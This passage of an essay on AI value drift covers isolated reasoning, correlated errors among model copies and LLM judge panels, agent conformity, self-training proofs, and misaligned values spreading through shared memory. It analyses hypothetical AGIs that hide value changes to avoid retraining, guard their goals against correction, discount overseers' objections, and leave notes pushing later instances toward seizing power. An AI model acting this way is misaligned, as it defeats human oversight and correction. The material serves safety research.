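Values could also drift without a chatbot's feedback if small changes accumulate and nothing reverses them. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, not estimates of how fast real values change.

Suppose a value starts at 0 on some scale, and each period of reflection moves it by 1, up or down at random. Many of the moves cancel out, so after n steps its typical distance from the start is √n, which is 10 after 100 steps. Now suppose that outside correction also closes a tenth of the existing gap at each step. If v is the average squared distance, its next value is

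0.81 × v + 1,

which settles at about 5.3. The typical distance is the square root of that, about 2.3.

By contrast, a steady push of 0.1 a step in one direction moves the value by 10 in 100 steps if nothing corrects it. With correction, the value stops moving when the gap reaches 1, because correcting a tenth of the gap then cancels the push.

| | After 100 steps, uncorrected | After 10,000 steps, uncorrected | Corrected, either case |
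|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps of 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Steady push of 0.1 a step | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

In the long run, a steady push in one direction, even one too small to notice, matters more than random changes ten times its size. Speed matters too, because an AGI that thought a hundred times faster than a person would take 10,000 steps of reasoning in the time the person took 100.

Correction helps only if its target is right. If outsiders pulled the value towards 20, it would settle near 20, further from its start than 100 steps without correction would usually take it. The staff at the Carlisle school would have called what they did to their pupils correction. The illustration also treats the starting point as right. By that standard, it would have been better if Thomas Clarkson had forgotten about slavery after winning his prize.

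### What a brain-like AGI would want

Whether an AGI's values would drift like this depends on where those values come from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera who has worked on this question for years, expects future AGI to be brain-like. Nobody has built such a system, so his account is still a theory, and it is based partly on a theory about the brain that other scientists have not confirmed.

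In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two kinds of learning that happen side by side. One is learning facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, which adds to what a person knows without changing what they want. The other is learning desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The reward function drives this second kind of learning by marking some experiences as good and others as bad. In people, according to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the reward function consists of innate drives, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, that sit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write it as code.

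Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that today's language models are different because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and pick up human habits in the process. A brain-like AGI would imitate people only if it had a reason to. If it saw a man queueing for ice cream, it would learn that people who queue get ice cream, but it wouldn't want to join the queue unless it already wanted ice cream. It would learn about kindness in the same way, as a fact about other people. Byrnes expects it to be as callous as a sociopath unless its developers do further work on its reward function. Such an AGI would not have been attracted by the warm welcome that drew Chris Edwards to the Moonies' farm.

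Byrnes would like to prevent this callousness by borrowing from human social drives. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. *Social drives 2* (2025) describes Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire seem to think well of us, and unpleasant when they seem to think badly of us. People also have two matching drives towards enemies, which reward seeing them suffer and picking fights with them, but Byrnes would probably leave those out of an AGI.

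He thinks Sympathy Reward is not enough by itself, because an AGI that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward counters this by leading people to respect one another's wishes and take pride in following social norms.

Both drives can operate when nobody else is there. A person who sees a large spider and then closes her eyes is still afraid, because she believes the spider is nearby. Similarly, she can get a little Approval Reward by imagining how she would look to her friends. Byrnes guesses that an ordinary person might do this 10,000 times a day, although nobody has measured it. He thinks the habit shapes people's self-image. A man whose friends admire readers will think of his reading as part of who he really is, but if they admired hikers and looked down on reading, he would think of it as a bad habit that keeps him from his walks.

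Solitary thought can also weaken sympathy. Other people's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and helping them is only one way to stop the discomfort. According to *Social drives 1*, people also look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that he is fine. An AGI with the same drive would be tempted to do the same. If it reasoned alone, the sufferer would not be there to contradict it, and the temptation could act like the steady push in the illustration.

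### Does decency need company?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist argue over whether these motives would survive in an AGI far more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time about which was right.

The pessimist thinks people behave well partly because they might get caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A sufficiently capable AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so fear of being caught wouldn't hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them adore it, which would make it more like a cult's leader than a member.

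The optimist replies that some people try to live up to what Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would think of them. They can't be seeking the character's actual approval, so this kind of pride doesn't depend on anyone watching. They also don't try to brainwash the character into liking them.

The pessimist says people might stay decent for a while on their own, but in the long run they need real experiences of approval and of getting caught. Without social contact, the pessimist argues, people start to behave badly or irrationally, and the same happens when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need occasional contact to stay decent, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an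 AGI.

The optimist then looks more closely at Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. So he seems to care less about other people's reactions than about being honest and correct, which are part of how he sees himself. He concludes that some decent motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. He favours an AGI that takes pride in finding and sharing the truth.

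Neither side has much evidence. Byrnes says that he may be unusual, and Lee was hardly isolated, since he had to answer to colleagues, voters and foreign governments. The studies of solitary confinement are also weak evidence for the pessimist's claim about isolated people, because they describe panic and hallucinations but not dishonesty. The Bennington graduates are more relevant. Their convictions lasted best in like-minded company, which suggests that values need some support from other people.

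If people need occasional contact, the illustration suggests that it could be quite rare. Suppose a friend visits only once every 50 steps and each time halves the randomly drifting value's distance from its start. Just before each visit, the value would typically be about 8 from its start, however long this went on.

Byrnes has also suggested why people don't become callous towards friends who are far away. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he proposes that the brain learns to recognise people from faces, voices and touch, and updates this learning only when someone is present. A person who is alone still feels compassion for people she thinks about and does not unlearn it, so on this theory isolation would leave her compassion roughly unchanged.

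This supports the optimist's view if the theory is right and programmers can build something similar. But a reader of the essay objected that people once lived beside slaves and felt no compassion for them, and that much of morality comes from culture. If the reader is right, an AGI cut off from human culture would lose more than Byrnes's theory implies.

### Two dilemmas

Pausing this kind of learning creates its own problem, which Byrnes calls "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system labels situations for an AGI as good or bad, honest or dishonest, and the AGI develops gut reactions from the labels. If the labelling never stops, new technology will eventually bring situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended, and the AGI will learn the wrong reactions from them. For example, if the labels come from human feedback, the AGI might discover that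 it can get good ones by threatening people. But if the labelling stops, the AGI will keep learning facts, and its old reactions will gradually lose their original meaning.

In terms of the illustration, the choice is between correction towards a target that may be wrong and no correction at all.

His other dilemma is whether programmers should lock in a value such as the wrongness of torture. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want after it has learned much more and the world has changed. If they do, they rule out moral progress and make the AGI brittle, because a fixed rule may stop making sense in a world very different from the one they wrote it for.

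Byrnes finds all four options unacceptable, and adds that humanity would face the same dilemmas without AGI. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating the reactions and leave the values open, because that is how people already live. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because people's values change over years or generations, while others can see and object, and an AGI's values might change as much before anyone had read its notes.

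Byrnes thinks keeping an AGI away from new technology would only partly avoid the trouble, because rigorous armchair philosophy could severely change its concepts even if nothing in the world around it changed. He believes many ordinary ideas about what is good rest on confused notions of things like consciousness and free will, which would not survive a better understanding. An AGI that cared about "what people want" might decide, after enough thought, that wanting is not a real thing. It would then have to work out what, if anything, it still cared about.

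The conversions in earlier sections are mild by comparison. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that even losing faith in God is not a very severe change of this kind, because the former believer still thinks the world contains himself, other people and ordinary matter. The followers at Heaven's Gate also still believed in people, despite their very odd beliefs about where people come from and where they go.

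Byrnes also thinks an AGI would handle new cases worse than a person would. A person deciding whether a strange new way of life counts as "human flourishing" consults her own sense of what is good. An AGI that had learned the phrase but lacked human-like social instincts could only judge how well the new case matched the old ones. Byrnes expects its mistakes to be blatant, though he admits this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it". His claim that concepts change with thought is better supported, since this happens to philosophy students. It is much less certain how far an AGI's concepts would change, and whether its values would change with them.

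### What would carry over from cults

Some of the processes in high-control groups need a body, a family or a persuader. Others need only a lack of correction.

| Process | What it relies on in people | In an AGI reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and humiliation | A body that needs sleep, and shame | Unlikely to apply |
| Cutting off friends | Loneliness, and the loss of people who disagree | Only the loss of disagreement |
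| Exit costs | Family, housing or salvation to lose | Few, unless changing its mind has a penalty |
| Charismatic authority | Someone to admire | Only if its drives give it someone to admire |
| Justifying past sacrifices | The wish to seem consistent and sensible | Possible if it takes pride in a self-image |
| Discrediting outsiders | Trust in the person who gives the warning | Possible without anyone giving a warning |
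| Long arguments with unchecked steps | No one to find the mistake | Applies fully |

The biggest difference is in motive. Many recruits were unhappy, looking for a purpose or short of close ties outside the group. An AGI could be isolated without being lonely. Byrnes thinks loneliness is a separate drive in the human brain and sees no use for it in an AGI, so programmers who followed his advice would leave it out. An AGI also has no children to lose in a custody fight, but if its developers would retrain it for expressing the wrong values, it would have a reason to hide a change of heart, much as the nurse might hide hers. The threat of retraining would affect what it said more than what it valued.

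Approval Reward would bring back some of the human weaknesses. Byrnes points out that programmers could choose which people an AGI admires, something parents can't do for their teenagers. Cult leaders have to win recognition from their followers, but whoever controlled the AGI's code could write that recognition into it. Even with well-chosen people to admire, an AGI might learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how honest it seems.

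An AGI with human-like social drives might also react to isolation as Hoffman thought people do. If it had a system for recognising people and met none, that system might begin to detect people who weren't there. Nobody knows whether this would happen, but programmers could presumably test for it.

An AGI could come to discount outsiders' objections without a leader telling it to. Suppose it reasons much better than the people who check its work. It may conclude, correctly, that they would object to many of its sound arguments because they couldn't follow them. If it expects objections to its sound conclusions as often as to its mistaken ones, an objection won't change its confidence, just as accusations didn't shake the group member whose leader had told her to expect them. She had reason to doubt her leader, but the AGI would have reached this expectation through its own reasoning, perhaps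 from good evidence.

The AGI would go wrong if it applied this to every objection. People who can't follow a proof may still notice that its conclusion would get them killed, and they are more likely to say so when it is true.

### Would it guard its values?

Edwards went to the farm expecting dinner and did not foresee what he would become. An AGI might recognize that a situation would change it in a similar way, and refuse to enter it. Bostrom (2012) argued that artificial agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Keeping their current goals is usually counted among these, because an agent that wants something to happen next year is more likely to bring it about if it still wants it then.

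In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years campaigning to prevent nuclear war and is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He would refuse, because he wants the campaign to succeed. People also avoid cigarettes so they don't start wanting them. An AGI could protect its desires in similar ways, and might also be able to edit the code that updates them.

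Byrnes considers this argument a very strong default but not a certainty, because an agent can have other desires that favour change. Many people are glad that their values changed as they got older and think they are wiser for it. He attributes much of this to Approval Reward. Someone whose friends admire personal growth will want to grow, and will not be especially attached to her current values. This creates an awkward trade-off, because an AGI that owed its decency to human-like drives might welcome changes to its values, while a ruthless AGI with a fixed goal would have the strongest reason to guard them.

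Even an AGI that wanted to keep its values could guard only against the changes it noticed. An argument is harder to recognise as a threat than a drug is, because someone it convinces feels that he has understood something. If an AGI concluded that real kindness sometimes requires deceiving people for their own good, it would probably think that it used to be naive about kindness, not that it had become less kind. This would be Nguyen's application capture, but without an institution to supply the new standard.

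Regular checks would help only if the AGI compared itself with a record from the start. In the illustration, any daily check loose enough to allow random steps of 1 would miss a push of 0.1, but a comparison with the original record would reveal the full distance of 10. The AGI would then have to use its present concepts to decide whether the change was progress or a mistake. A record of Clarkson's opinions from before his essay would also have shown a large change, and he would have been right to keep his new opinions.

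In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist debate a case like this. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect their norms. It might gradually shift those norms until people agreed to spend their lives on drugs, without breaking the norms of the moment or even meaning to change them. The optimist answers that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single far-sighted AGI would notice the pattern and disapprove. Byrnes concludes that the problem could happen but is not inevitable. He thinks there is probably some strength of Sympathy Reward that matters without overriding everything else, but he does not know what it is.

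The optimist's answer is most convincing when the AGI already has a clear idea of what it wants to avoid. An AGI could watch for a society on drugs because that is easy to describe in advance. A mistaken idea of kindness that nobody has thought of yet is much harder to watch for. To detect that kind of mistake, an AGI would need to hear from someone who had not reached the same view by the same reasoning, such as the people it was about to deceive. It could ask a copy of itself, but the copy might well be convinced for the same reasons.

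## Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

An AGI that had reached a surprising conclusion about kindness could start a thousand copies of itself and ask each one whether the conclusion was right. If they all said yes, it might feel much more certain. Agreement among a thousand people who saw the same car accident would be good evidence, because they stood in different places and would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But the copies all had the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they have also read the same notes, their agreement adds little to what the first copy said.

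What their agreement is worth depends on r, the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, the copies always err together. Suppose n copies each estimate some quantity, and the error of each estimate has variance v, its average squared size. The error of their average then has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent estimates it would be v/m. The two are equal when m is

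n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

so this is the effective number of independent opinions. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.5, it is 1,000/500.5, or about 2.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Survey statisticians use the same formula to allow for neighbours who give similar answers. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated these limits for experts and other sources whose errors are related, and found them surprisingly low.

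The effective number is an average over many questions, and a unanimous answer can be even weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 copies are each right 80% of the time. On half of all questions, a shared assumption determines their answer, so they all agree. On the other half they err independently, so the overall correlation between their errors is 0.5. About 800 copies will be right on each independent question, so the majority is practically never wrong. The copies are unanimous only when the shared assumption determines their answer, and then they are right 80% of the time, just like a single copy. In this example, a vote of 800 to 200 is therefore much better evidence than a unanimous one.

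### Shared and private errors

Some of a copy's errors are private, such as a slip in a long calculation, and others are shared with the other copies, such as a false assumption from training. If the shared part has variance s and the private part has variance p, the correlation r between two copies' errors is s/(s + p). Averaging the answers of many copies removes nearly all of the private error but none of the shared error. A thousand copies could therefore be very good at finding a slip in an argument and still all fail to notice that its premise is wrong.

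Giving copies separate evidence helps because they then share fewer errors. If they all read the same misleading report, they will all be misled, but if each reads a different report, many of their errors will cancel out. Different training should do the same for errors that come from training. Giving a copy a different role, such as looking for objections, might lead it to consider things the others skip, although it will still have the same knowledge and blind spots.

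Making the copies more random lowers r but doesn't make their average more accurate. If s and p are both 1, then r is 0.5 and many copies are worth about two. If extra randomness raises p to 3, r falls to 0.25 and the copies appear to be worth four, but the error of their average still has a variance of 1. Each copy is now less reliable, so it takes more of them to match the same accuracy.

### Panels of different models

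Developers often use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two answers is better, and hope that several judges will correct one another. Researchers have measured how often these judges make the same mistakes, mostly in panels of different models, which should share fewer errors than copies of one model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Agreement still carried some information, because the panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous, while a typical judge was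 right on about 68% of items. Different prompts, different amounts of randomness and more sophisticated ways of counting the votes made little difference.

By the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes. This comparison is biased in people's favor, because an error that most annotators made would have counted as the right answer. Some of the models' shared errors may also have been reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose.

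*SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, that checked product labels for online shops. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new family. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with the leading commercial ones on pairs of answers where the better one was already known.

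| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models combined with different prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same study: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same study: six commercial and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

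GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet their errors were the most alike. The three models were also the most accurate, at 91 to 93%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

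Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, good judges will all appear to err on those items, which would account for more than a third of the errors of a judge that scores 92%. Such mistakes would matter much less for the small models, which were wrong over a third of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives even higher figures. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the models learned from much the same internet text and went through similar tuning. But these figures are harder to interpret, because forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 20% chance will all be wrong in the same direction if it happens. Two excellent human forecasters would also show a high correlation, so the figures do not establish that the models share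 a flaw.

In one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, changing the prompt had no measurable effect on the correlations. Changing the model family clearly helped in one dataset but not in another. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their final training correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. Combining strong and weak models helped most, because they tended to fail on different items. Even so, GPT, Claude and Grok reached a correct majority slightly more often than the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%), since independent errors are of limited use when there are too many of them.

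Copies of one model can make similar choices even when they have nearly unlimited freedom. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model set out to build a game, and 18 of them gave their first code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could make anything they thought impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program.

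### A shared taste

Models may also prefer the way other models write. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. They chose the model's description more often than human judges did. For products, models chose GPT-4's description 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

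The result is less clear for academic papers, because the model-written abstracts may be good. In a 2024 draft of the same study, Laurito and colleagues found that research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time. The models in the published study are also old now, and newer ones could have different preferences.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing over other models', a bias that a judge from another company would help to correct. A model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than its general taste would predict, which could easily be chance. The study could have missed a preference of 3 points or less, but the models' shared taste was more than ten times that size. A second model from another company would therefore probably have much the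 same bias.

This could make outside correction less effective for an AGI that consulted other models. Those models might rate an argument more highly because a model had written it, and a human objection might seem weaker to them because its prose was clumsy. Laurito and colleagues tested choices between products, papers and films, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for moral arguments.

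### When agents hear one another

The agents in these panels gave their answers separately. If they can read each other's answers first, their errors may become more alike. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's experiment for 12 open models. Each model answered questions after seeing seven supposed participants give the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the participants' answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Some groups were real, such as AI and human, while others were only colours.

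Asch's students were much less likely to follow the group when a single partner answered correctly, but the models were not. A correct answer from another member of a model's own group hardly changed how often the model followed the group, and one from an outsider made it more likely to follow the group's mistake, raising the rate to 21.4%. Nguyen describes this sort of reaction in echo chambers, although nobody had warned the models about outsiders. The effect was weakest when the outsider was human.

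Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7%, and most differences between groups became too small to distinguish from chance. The larger figures therefore apply mainly to models that answer immediately. Capable agents usually reason first, so they may conform less than these results suggest.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied questions with no correct answer, such as whether a country should increase immigration. They ran 25 agents on one small open model and gave them different jobs and opinions, with equal numbers on each side. The agents discussed a question for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents spent ten rounds rereading and revising only their own answers.

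When the agents worked alone, the variance in their opinions fell by an average of 44%. Most of this drop happened between the first two rounds, perhaps partly because only the first prompt told them to match the strength of their assigned opinion. When they held discussions, the variance fell by 70 to 86%, depending on who could read whom. Groups ended up less varied than the solitary agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion was on the same side.

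Under the averaging model, these evenly divided groups would have ended in the middle, whereas 21 groups ended with every agent at the same extreme. Discussion often pushes people who already lean the same way further in that direction, but these groups had started out balanced. Fadel and colleagues did not test whether the groups were moving towards the model's underlying opinion. They used small models and told about half of the agents to favour information that supported their beliefs, so larger models with ordinary instructions might behave differently.

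Three sets of instructions for preserving disagreement mostly delayed its loss by about one round. One set had the agents answer twice, with the arguments in a different order each time, and change their minds only if both answers moved in the same direction. This set preserved more variety than the other two, but the variance still fell by half in most runs. Groups had already made about two-thirds of their total shift by the second round, so Fadel and colleagues advise collecting each agent's judgment before it reads any others.

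Giving the agents different evidence should help, but only if they share it and listen to each other. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that would have shown the other was better. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups using its other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

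Anthropic concludes that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". The post gives no figures for the models' abstract understanding, though the group decisions support the conclusion that they don't act on it unprompted. Mythos 5's score suggests that more capable models may partly overcome this problem. Even those models would be unable to correct an error that was in all of their evidence.

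### Wang and colleagues' proof

The agents in those experiments kept the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that retrain themselves on what they have written. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, but the paper's mathematics describes a simpler closed system. Wang and colleagues argue that no society of agents can keep training itself in complete isolation and stay as safe as it was.

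They represent safety by a human standard, H, which gives the probability that an ideally safe system would produce each possible text. In each round, the agents write N pieces of text, perhaps discard some by a rule of their own, and retrain on the rest. Let W be all the agents' weights before a round and W′ their weights afterwards. The society is isolated if

P(W′ | W, H) = P(W′ | W).

Once we know the agents' present weights, knowing the human standard would not help us predict their next weights. The agents may already have learned a great deal about the standard, but they receive no new information about it.

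It follows that

I(H; W′) ≤ I(H; W),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This is a well-known theorem called the data processing inequality. A photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a line that the first copy lost, and agents that learn only from themselves can't recover a lost fact about human standards except by luck.

To argue that information actually is lost, Wang and colleagues turn to rare behaviour. If some safe behaviour makes up a share q of what the agents write, the chance that it is missing from all N samples is

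(1 − q)^N ≤ e^(−Nq).

Suppose the agents recognise and refuse an unusual kind of dangerous request in one text out of 10,000. If a training round uses 10,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none contains such a refusal. With 1,000 samples, the chance is 90%. When the refusal is missing, nothing in the training data directly reinforces it, so it may become rarer and more likely to be missing from the next round.

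### What the proof leaves open

The inequality rules out a gain in information but does not require a loss. Both sides would stay equal if the agents copied their weights unchanged from one round to the next, or if every update could be reversed exactly. The inequality also requires treating H as uncertain, because mutual information with a single fixed standard is always zero.

An agent can also have information about a standard without obeying it. It could remember exactly what people consider safe and do the opposite, with no change in the inequality. Similarly, a former believer can often recite the values she has given up.

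The decline itself depends on an extra assumption. Wang and colleagues assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from a round, its expected share falls to at most

(1 − η) × q,

plus a small remainder, where η is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If η were 0.1, a behaviour that was missing for ten rounds in a row would lose about 65% of its share, ignoring the remainder. This is plausible, since neural networks often forget what they don't practise. But practising one kind of refusal may also strengthen others, and how widely that benefit spreads is something to measure in each system.

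Sampling alone does not favour unsafe behaviour. Suppose agents reproduced each behaviour exactly as often as it appeared in the last round's samples. A refusal with a share of one in 10,000 would disappear in 37% of cases and become more common, on average, in the rest, so its expected share would stay the same. Once the refusal disappeared it could not return, which is a danger, but a rare harmful behaviour could be lost in the same way.

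Wang and colleagues also count a loss of variety as a departure from the standard, even if everything the agents still write is harmless, so a society that answered every question with the same polite refusal would have drifted by their measure. They formally conclude that isolated self-training "typically" moves away from the standard if some safe behaviour has become rare enough to be missed, which is a more cautious claim than the word "impossible" in their abstract.

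One of their remedies suggests that isolation isn't the whole problem. They propose comparing the agents with the original model at intervals and restoring an earlier version if the agents have changed too much. A saved copy of the original contains no new information about human standards, so a society could keep one and still meet their definition of isolation. Keeping it would break only their rule that every agent retrains in every round. The copy could stop the agents from forgetting what they once knew, but it couldn't correct what the original had wrong.

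### Experiments on closed systems

Wang and colleagues also ran two systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds each. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another learned to answer them, and both updated their weights. In the second, agents talked to one another and updated a memory with summaries of what they had learned. They tested the agents from each round on 50 harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's safety training, and on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

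In the system that updated its weights, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Attacks succeeded more often, and the agents answered fewer of the 817 questions correctly. The system with a memory became vulnerable to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the summaries preserved and repeated the agents' mistakes.

These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that isolation was the cause. Wang and colleagues report no comparison run in which similar agents trained for 20 rounds with some outside correction. Any further training might have weakened the model's safety. Xiangyu Qi and others, whose harmfulness scale Wang and colleagues use, state in the title of their 2023 paper that fine-tuning can compromise safety "even when users do not intend to". The model was also far from safe at the start, with a score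 under attack of 3.6, which is closer to extreme harm than to none.

We can't learn anything from the proof about agents whose weights never change, because it describes a society entirely by its weights. If a thousand such agents talked for a month, their weights would contain as much information about human standards at the end as at the start. But their behaviour could still change a great deal, because what they write also depends on what they have just read. Fadel and colleagues' agents had fixed weights, and most of their disagreement was gone by the second round.

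## How norms and values spread among AI agents

A language-model agent usually starts a task with the same weights as every other copy and no memory of earlier tasks. But if it can leave notes for later agents, what it picks up during one task can affect the next. Suppose an agent decides that a rule is unfair and writes this in a shared file. A second agent reads the file, agrees, and adds another argument. When a tenth agent opens the file, nine others seem to have reached the same view independently, but eight of them had read the first note before agreeing.

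### Notes in a shared memory

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), AI safety researcher Alex Mallen described how misaligned values could spread from one AI instance to later ones. His example is an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does something trivial about this, such as replacing filler text with more pleasant words. Occasionally it leaves a note in a memory bank that people can't read, so that later instances will care more about AI welfare. Over time, a passing complaint could become a lasting aim strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company.

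The memory might be a text file, a store of neural activations, or the code and chat messages that all the agents share. A company might also retrain the model every few days on recent work.

Mallen thinks dangerous aims are especially likely to spread this way. An agent with a long-term aim has a reason to influence later agents, because they could help achieve it, while an agent that aims only to finish its current task has no such reason. Long-term aims could therefore be common among the notes even if they were rare among the agents.

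Whether an aim takes hold depends on how many new notes each note leads to. Suppose 20 later agents read each note. If 4% of them adopt its aim and write a new note, each note leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the chain dies out after about five notes in all (1/(1 − 0.8)). If 6% do, each note leads to 1.2 new ones on average, and the 20th round alone produces about 38 notes (1.2^20). A test of the model before release might not detect the difference, since nearly every agent would ignore the note in both cases.

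In 2025 Mallen described the spread of misalignment during deployment as a speculative risk. Nobody had seen a clear example, and he didn't know whether values would spread through text, activations or retraining. By 2026, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he considered it the most plausible near-term way for an AI to come to work consistently against its developers. He still thought this quite unlikely, because current AIs are not good enough at stealth and long-term planning.

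His observed case was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This suggests a trait can spread through public posts a chatbot reads. But many of those posts came from people, and using a name for a while is very different from having a long-term aim.

### Two copies in conversation

Copies of a model can also lead each other into unexpected behavior without a memory file. For the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In nearly all of these conversations, the two soon began discussing consciousness, a word that appeared about 96 times in an average conversation. Within 30 turns, the instances in most conversations were thanking each other profusely and celebrating cosmic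 unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. In tests where the model had a task to do, sometimes a harmful one, it also ended up in this state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. Anthropic had not intended to train it to do this.

Both instances probably leaned towards the subject from the start, so neither needed to convert the other. Each enthusiastic reply made the other instance more enthusiastic, much as like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other. When the instances could end the conversation, they usually did after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began, so they do not seem to have been trying to reach it.

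In April 2026 Anthropic reported the same kind of test on newer models, with 200 conversations for each. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, but in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 mostly ended up exchanging single emoji. More than half of the conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview ended with the two discussing why they couldn't stop talking. Anthropic was unsure whether these differences were personalities or only trained habits of style. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, does not list such a test.

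Copies can also arrive at the same behavior without influencing each other. In an experiment by Anthropic, several agents in separate runs called their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no guidance on the subject. If that title appeared throughout a network of agents, it could look as if it had spread from one to another. To show that one agent influenced another, researchers have to compare agents that saw the first agent's output with similar agents that did not.

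### Moltbook's religion

Moltbook, a social network, opened in late January 2026 to AI agents only, with people allowed to watch (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026). By 3 March it had 2.9 million registered agents and 12 million comments (*How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, 2026). Within days of the launch, agents were posting sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes about a mock religion called Crustafarianism, using phrases such as "infinite context, eternal prompt, amen".

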